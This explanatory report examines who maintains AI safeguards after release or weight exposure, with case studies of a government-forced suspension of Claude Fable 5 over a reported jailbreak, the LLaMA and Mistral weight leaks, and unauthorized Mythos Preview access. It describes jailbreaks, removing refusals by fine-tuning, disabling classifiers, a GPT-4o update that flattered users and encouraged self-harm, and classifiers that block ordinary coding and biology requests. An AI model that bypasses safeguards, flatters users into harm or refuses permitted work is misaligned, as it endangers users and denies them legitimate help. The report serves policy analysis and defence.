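# Who is responsible for safeguards after a frontier AI model is released or its weights are exposed

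## What safeguards are and who can still act on a released model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, with abilities at or near the highest available at the time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training and determine how it answers. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. Developers add safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from causing harm or keep people from using it for harm. Safeguards need upkeep for as long as the model is in use, because people find ways around them and somebody has to notice and respond. Who can do that depends largely on who holds the weights.

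With a closed-weight model, only the developer (the organisation that trained the model) or its cloud partners hold the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training code and data private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Weights are exposed when people outside the developer's control hold them, whether through release, theft or a leak.

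### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a fake bank email that asks customers for their passwords. If the model refuses because it was trained to, that is a model-level safeguard. It is part of the weights, so every copy includes it. The company running the chatbot may also use a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks ones like this before the model processes them. That is a system-level safeguard, and it works only where the operator keeps it on.

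Both kinds of safeguard can fail on a closed model. A jailbreak, for instance, is a request worded to get past the safeguards without changing the weights. If the weights are exposed, the person running a copy can bypass the safeguards more easily by leaving out the classifier and training away the refusals. Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes external filters as trivial to disable, but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies building products.

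OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Businesses would need to add their own safeguards to match the ones OpenAI runs on its own service. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, which can do part of that job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the tool is a classifier that sorts content according to the operator's written policy. The operator still has to install it, write the policy and keep it running.

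### Five parties and six duties

Besides the developer, four parties can still act on a released model. A modifier changes the model, for example by further training. A host either distributes the weights, as the website Hugging Face does, or runs the model for others in the cloud. Of the two, only the cloud host can see requests to the model. A deployer uses the model in its own product or operations. Governments set rules, receive reports and can sometimes order a company to act. One company can fill several of these roles.

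Once a model is in use, six duties need an owner:

- watching for misuse, by looking at how people use the model and investigating suspicious patterns
- receiving flaw reports, through a channel that outsiders can find and that somebody reads
- repairing safeguards, by retraining the model or changing the filters around it
- withdrawing access, from closing one account to taking the whole model offline
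- warning users that something is wrong and telling them what to do about it
- reporting serious incidents to the authorities

A safeguard owner is a party with both the duty and the means to keep a given safeguard working. The table shows only who has the means to perform each duty, whatever the law requires.

| Duty | Developer serves the model | Developer has published the weights | Weights stolen or leaked |
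|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Developer, across its whole service | Cloud hosts and deployers, each for their own users; the developer sees only public signs and its own service | Nobody, for private copies; developer and hosts can look for public ones |
| Receiving flaw reports | Developer | Developer, modifiers, hosts and deployers, if they keep a channel open | Developer, for the original model |
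| Repairing safeguards | Developer, for all users at once | Developer can offer a new version; whoever runs a copy decides whether to install it | Developer, on its own service only |
| Withdrawing access | Developer | Hosts can remove downloads or close accounts; existing copies keep working | Hosts can remove copies they find; private copies keep working |
| Warning users | Developer, directly | Developer by public notice; hosts and deployers can reach their own users | Developer or government, by public notice |
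| Reporting to authorities | Developer | Whichever party learns of the incident | Developer, if it detects the loss; others who find a copy |

The left-hand column is the strongest because a developer that hosts a model has many controls over its use. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list monitoring, rate limits, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy, but if it also sells access to the same model, it keeps them over its paying customers.

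That column can also overstate developers' control over closed models. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) disputes the idea that developers of closed models can always revoke access on their own, and notes that users have defeated closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning (further training) on developers' own services. The table shows what a developer could do, but a company able to take every action listed may still fail to monitor its service or respond to messages.

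Safeguards are hardest to enforce when a model's weights are stolen. A company that builds on a published model usually has customers, a reputation and a legal address, but people who steal weights face none of the legal or commercial pressures that push developers towards caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they could strip the safeguards from the most capable models.

### Why a release cannot be taken back

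Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why open-weight models are hard to manage. Users can disable external safety tools and tamper with the weights. No central party can monitor use or enforce a policy, and researchers struggle to find out where a model has spread. The supply chain is also longer, since people in different countries may modify and re-upload a model several times. One careless or hostile modifier can introduce a hidden flaw, and the longer chain makes it harder to work out who is responsible for it.

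Their clearest example compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

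Deleting a released model quickly does not help much either. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* (2024) reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere.

Google faced a version of the same problem in 2025 with Gemma, an open-weight model that had invented a criminal accusation against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to software developers, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. The senator's office objected in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that developers had already put the same weights into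 hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. Her office was a party to the dispute, but it was right about how open weights work.

Taking down a model's download page still slows its spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, and a developer can get people to stop using a bad model sooner by offering a safer replacement. Casual users may never look for another copy, but a determined user needs only one surviving file.

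Open-weight models are also harder to repair after release. A developer can fix a closed model without its customers doing anything, because their next requests go to the fixed version. A fix to an open-weight model is a new file, which each deployer has to hear about, decide is worth the trouble, download, test in its own product and switch to. Anyone who has modified the old weights may also have to make those changes again. People who removed the safeguards on purpose will not install the fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. This statement is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

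How much this matters in practice depends partly on the model's size. The smaller of OpenAI's two open models runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, so many of their users may rent access from a cloud host. A host that installs a repair protects all its customers at once. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) says it is unclear how much people prefer cloud versions to running models themselves.

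### Who ought to do what

Partnership on AI, a non-profit, also made one of the more detailed attempts to divide up the work, in a document that came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. The document lists fifteen measures and names the parties that should lead on each. Developers and the companies that build applications should lead on monitoring, with support from modifiers and hosts. Developers, hosts and application builders should all run channels for reporting incidents. Hosts and application builders should enforce the rules and report severe violations to the authorities. Developers and hosts should work together to retire a dangerous model.

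Partnership on AI acknowledges that hosts and developers have limited control. A host can enforce rules mainly through user accounts, so it has more control over the people who upload models than over those who download them. A developer can announce that it has retired a model, but cannot switch off the systems that others have built from it. Partnership on AI also cites research suggesting that some responsibilities can go unmet when so many parties are involved. Its own list leaves such a gap, because none of the fifteen measures is a separate duty to warn people already running a model about a newly discovered flaw. The division of responsibilities is also not binding, since it only records what a workshop thought sensible.

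"Responsible" can mean three things. A party may be able to act, obliged to act, or liable, meaning that it has to answer for the harm afterwards, usually by paying. Often only some of these are true of the same party. A download site can delete a dangerous file whether or not the law requires it to. Meta's licence obliged users not to put its open-weight models to military use, but some allegedly did, and Meta had no good way to enforce the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the episode as evidence that licence terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

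Liability is the least settled of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. Tse and colleagues still treated this as an open question in November.

### Two principles for assigning responsibility

Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) argues that people are responsible for what they control, drawing on experience with Drupal, the free website software that Buytaert founded. When someone privately reports a security hole in Drupal, its security team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. The team is responsible for the fix and the timing of the disclosure because it controls both, while site owners, who control their own sites, are responsible for upgrading them and for what they publish.

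The principle fits this case well and applies fairly easily to AI. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it, product builders for what the system is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have their own rules.

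If a developer's duties depend only on what it can still do, it can shed most of its later duties by publishing the weights, because it then loses most of its means of acting. Buytaert, a firm supporter of open weights, partly answers this objection by counting the release itself as a decision the developer controls. Buytaert accepts that, for a model that would make mass-casualty harm much easier, release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. Governments could then block publication, but only if doing so would actually reduce the danger.

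Under the rival principle, the developer must answer for harm it could have foreseen, because later parties cannot see the flaws they inherit. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, gives the example of a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The company can check summaries against real records, have staff review them and track errors, but it cannot easily find a weakness already in the model. If only this company has safety duties, the developer may take less care, much as a food supplier might if the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient and placed no duty on suppliers.

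*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game in which a developer first brings a product's safety to a level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². A downstream company then raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)², and the two share revenue of rβ₁. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety ends at 0.5. Now suppose the law requires only the downstream company to deliver at least 0.45. The developer can invest nothing, because the downstream company must reach 0.45 regardless. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.225, the downstream company's profit drops to 0.0225, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

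Laufer and colleagues also found that well-chosen minimum standards for both companies can raise safety more than a standard for either one alone. This supports putting duties on the developer as well as the deployer. But the result is theoretical and assumes that the two firms share revenue, and a developer that gives its weights away may have no such arrangement with the people who use them. The separate claim about hidden flaws rests on the medical example. Open weights weaken that claim somewhat, because a company that holds the file can examine the model more closely than a customer of a closed service can, if it has skilled staff.

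The two principles lead to the same answer for most of the doctors' notes case. The developer should test before release, take reports and publish fixes, and the medical company should install those fixes and check its own product. The principles differ when a modifier strips out the safeguards and passes the result on. Under the control principle, the blame lies mostly with the modifier and whoever then misuses the copy. Under the foreseeability principle, the developer shares some of the blame because it could predict that someone would strip out the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, retrained gpt-oss-120b for harmful uses before release to see how dangerous an altered copy could become.

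## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 three days after release

Claude Fable 5 is a closed-weight model, so its developer, the US company Anthropic, was able to carry out all six duties when it released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government forced the model offline for nearly three weeks over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial, the government thought it was a threat to national security, and nobody was responsible for settling the disagreement.

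### From release to restoration

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 has much heavier safeguards and went to the general public.

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working to stop people from bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SC Media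 reported that attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time in Anthropic's automated tests, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. But the UK institute needed only hours to build a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

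The report that led to the suspension came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models in the cloud. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of launch and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

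Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

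Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising what the letter meant in practice, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained suspended. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the order had also cut off the National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

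### How the classifiers work and what the repair cost

Fable 5's main protection against misuse for hacking is a set of classifiers that check both what users ask and what the model answers. If they flag a request as dangerous, they stop Fable 5 from responding, and Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead.

Deciding what to block is hard because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups:

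- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes breaking into a client's network with permission, or writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has a better way of knowing who is asking.
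- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of this but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** covers debugging, installing patches and similar work, which the classifiers should leave alone.

Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so blocking only requests that look clearly dangerous would let some dangerous ones through. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, a programmer who asks Fable 5 to check some ordinary code may get a response from Opus 4.8 instead.

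The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may reach only material inside the margin, which Anthropic would have allowed if it could sort requests perfectly. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and put Amazon's finding in this category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

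That label fits one of the Amazon researchers' results poorly. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Exploit development is on Anthropic's own high-risk list. The demonstration may well have been trivial, since even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could produce it. But the classifiers seem to have let through a kind of output they are meant to stop.

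To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not cover other techniques. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that more fixes followed. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be much stronger than anyone else's and still fail on the particular technique that officials are worried about.

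Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and of blocked questions about basic biology. The biology complaints may have had another cause, because the repair was aimed at hacking. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work. Without knowing how often harmless requests were flagged before and after the change, outsiders cannot judge whether blocking this one technique was worth the additional false alarms.

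### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. It also reported that all of the models it tested, at least eight, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could get the same help from other models.

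Anthropic ran those tests itself, but people outside the company also supported its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane.

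One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the bypass of Fable 5's classifiers matters more than the harmless output it produced, because the classifiers restrict a model that, by Anthropic's own description, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Showing that GPT-5.5 can match the output in Amazon's report does not fully answer this worry, because bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards would expose a less capable model.

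It matters how much further the technique could have gone. Anthropic says it exposed no abilities specific to Mythos, and officials have offered no public evidence that it did. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This suspicion should carry little weight, because according to Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Semafor could not establish the basis for it and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

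The government also objected to how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. That same week, Anthropic had disputed an AI hacker's separate claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported.

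I would be cautious, on this evidence, about the claim that a quick fix would have prevented everything.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

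### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way of describing how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up should mean a problem several times more serious. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

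- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique helps with
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless database-attack example from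 common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic's most useful example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbroken model finds this flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained something unavailable elsewhere, so assessors would have recorded a capability gain and gone on to score the other axes. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same finding would bring no capability gain and the rating would be zero.

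If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also score zero, because other models could do everything in the report. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's June argument. This is sensible for deciding which repairs to make first, but less helpful to an official who worries about what else is behind the classifiers, unless that official has a say in raising the score. The baseline also moves whenever someone releases a stronger model, so a behaviour that would have rated high in January could rate zero by December even if no one had improved a safeguard.

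CNAS proposed different axes a few days earlier: how universally a jailbreak works, whether it survives long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain it. The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to take in reports, reproduce the attack, test it on models from across the industry and assess the severity themselves, while Anthropic proposes to use its scale to decide its own response.

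In late November 2026, Anthropic's post still described the scale as an early draft, and there is no public sign that another developer or a government agency has adopted it.

### An export rule used as a recall

The Commerce Department had no general power to recall an AI model, so it used export law. It can privately notify a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often done this for semiconductor sales to China, but never on this scale. Officials also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Together, these rules meant that a licence requirement for foreign nationals could shut down a service for everyone.

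Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis is contestable. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export law did not cover remote use of cloud software when no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, to restrict every foreign person.

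Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. The government had not published the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess its legal basis from press reports. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Instead, on 30 June, Lutnick sent another letter that withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing them, no hearing and no appeal. Only weeks earlier, on 2 June, an executive order had set up a voluntary review of frontier models.

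As a means of withdrawing access, the method was fast and complete, but only because Anthropic still held the weights.

### Who held the six duties

Before the directive, Anthropic took reports through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers tell companies about flaws. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asked for universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one like Amazon's was not the program's main target. The table shows who held each duty and what changed.

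| Duty | Before the directive | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Anthropic, which looked for patterns of misuse and kept customer data for 30 days | Anthropic promised the government that it would proactively detect and address security risks |
| Receiving flaw reports | Anthropic, through HackerOne and direct contact | Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock |
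| Repairing safeguards | Anthropic, on its own timetable | Anthropic promised to start on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and to let the government test new safeguards |
| Withdrawing access | Anthropic, with cloud hosts able to cut off their own customers | The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing controls |
| Warning users | Anthropic | No new duty to warn customers about government orders |
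| Reporting to authorities | Anthropic, through its existing contacts; Amazon and other companies raised this jailbreak | Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and malicious activity |

Amazon told Anthropic directly before telling the government, so a missing reporting channel did not cause this crisis. The trouble came afterward, when Anthropic judged the report minor but Amazon, which had access to the White House, was still worried. Most researchers could not have escalated the matter to the White House. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outsiders effective reporting channels if anyone is to find and fix such flaws at scale.

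Customers learned of the shutdown as it happened, and Lutnick's terms do not require anyone to notify them of a future order. Spencer Fane therefore advises companies to seek contracts that require the AI vendor to tell them promptly once such an action has begun.

### What the directive changed

The government caused the shutdown. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would have switched it off without government action.

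The repair is harder to attribute. Anthropic had Amazon's report before the government did, and it kept customers' data partly to study and fix jailbreaks, so it would probably have dealt with this one eventually. But it considered the exposed behaviour harmless, and users were already complaining that the safeguards blocked too much, so it had little reason to rush out a classifier that would block more. The directive probably made the repair faster and stricter. The best evidence is the official's account that CAISI and the NSA sent Anthropic back to make further fixes.

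Much of Anthropic's new cooperation with government extends what it was already doing. It had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it describes its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, the monitoring team and the new HackerOne programme seem more like responses to the crisis, though Anthropic might eventually have added the last two anyway. Spencer Fane points out that the terms agreed with the government remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic is keeping to them.

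It is doubtful that the shutdown made anyone safer. No confirmed attack has used the technique, and attackers could apparently get the same help from other models throughout the shutdown. Defenders lost a tool they were using to find flaws, and a British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been relying on Fable 5. The government may have gained some assurance about the safeguards that it lacked on 12 June, but it could have sought this while the model stayed online, or during the weeks of testing before launch.

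The episode could also make the duty to report harder to fulfil. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that it might discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic has now promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, although the last one they heard about led to its best models being taken off the market within two days.

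## Who must prevent, report and respond to stolen or leaked weights

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening because only it and its cloud partners held the weights. A developer cannot switch off a stolen or leaked copy. It can help most by protecting the weights beforehand, and the leaks so far suggest that it can do little afterwards.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers in universities, companies, governments and civil society groups. Applicants had to accept a licence for non-commercial research, and Meta approved them case by case. Approved applicants received the weights themselves, so Meta then depended on them to keep to the terms.

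That arrangement lasted about a week, until a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. A torrent lets people download files in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon appeared and that someone asked Meta, on its own GitHub page, to add a link to one. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users also quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

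Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the company complained to GitHub that one user's copy was unauthorised and infringed its copyright, and that the copy went offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. These steps probably made LLaMA a little harder for casual users to find, but they did not remove the torrents, and 4chan users already said they were running the model on their own machines.

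Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta asserted ownership of the copies in its takedown requests, but in its statement it took no responsibility for what people might do with them. GitHub dealt with a file on its own site. In practice, nobody held people running copies at home to the terms of the licence.

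The US research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time. It cited LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. According to press reports, the Mistral model performed close to the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

No developer or government has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency with a stolen model would keep quiet and the developer might never notice the loss. Outsiders have got into other internal systems. In October 2026, *AI #192*, by the commentator thezvi, reported that red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in third-party products.

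Better protection for a model's weights would not stop rivals from copying some of its abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. US developers have complained to their government about this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how foreign buyers have acquired logs of other people's conversations with the models, which makes distillation hard to stop.

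### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, and kept it from general release because it was so good at hacking. The same day, a handful of people from a private online forum began using it without authorization. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that they kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

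Two suppliers were involved. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and this helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026). The group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. Anthropic could have had this problem even if it had protected its own systems perfectly.

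Bloomberg reported the access two weeks later, citing a person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's environment, which suggests that it learned of the access from outside, although it may have known more than it said. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the group had reached its core systems or anything else beyond the vendor's environment.

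The forum users could send requests to Mythos Preview, but nothing suggests that they held its weights. Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they were using, which would have left them with nothing to run. Meta never had that option with LLaMA. But a developer must detect unauthorized access before it can end it, and according to Fortune, the group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly when it cut them off.

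### RAND's security levels

The most widely used framework for protecting weights comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sets out five security levels, each matched to a more capable kind of attacker than the last. Level 2 is mostly good industry practice, applied without gaps. Only the higher levels cover theft by a company's own staff, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at Level 2.

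| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for the weights; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
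| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, except for copies in active service; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because frontier models are so large. RAND estimated in 2024 that their weights take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, copying a single terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. A model's written answers are much smaller, so in principle the limit need not disrupt service to customers. The experts disagreed about the measure, with some calling it extremely useful and nearly free and others expecting it to be ineffective and to badly hamper legitimate work.

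They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The disagreements grew with each security level. The most extreme views were that Level 3 would be enough against every attacker, and that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

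RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) made Level 3 more specific by listing 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST publishes. The controls cover 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed for a company to put in place step by step within six to twelve months. A detailed list is easier to audit than a general promise of strong security, but RAND is a research organisation and cannot make anyone adopt it.

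Leading developers seem to be already at or just below this level. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below Level 3. The ratings came from two unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check them. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for frontier companies in general.

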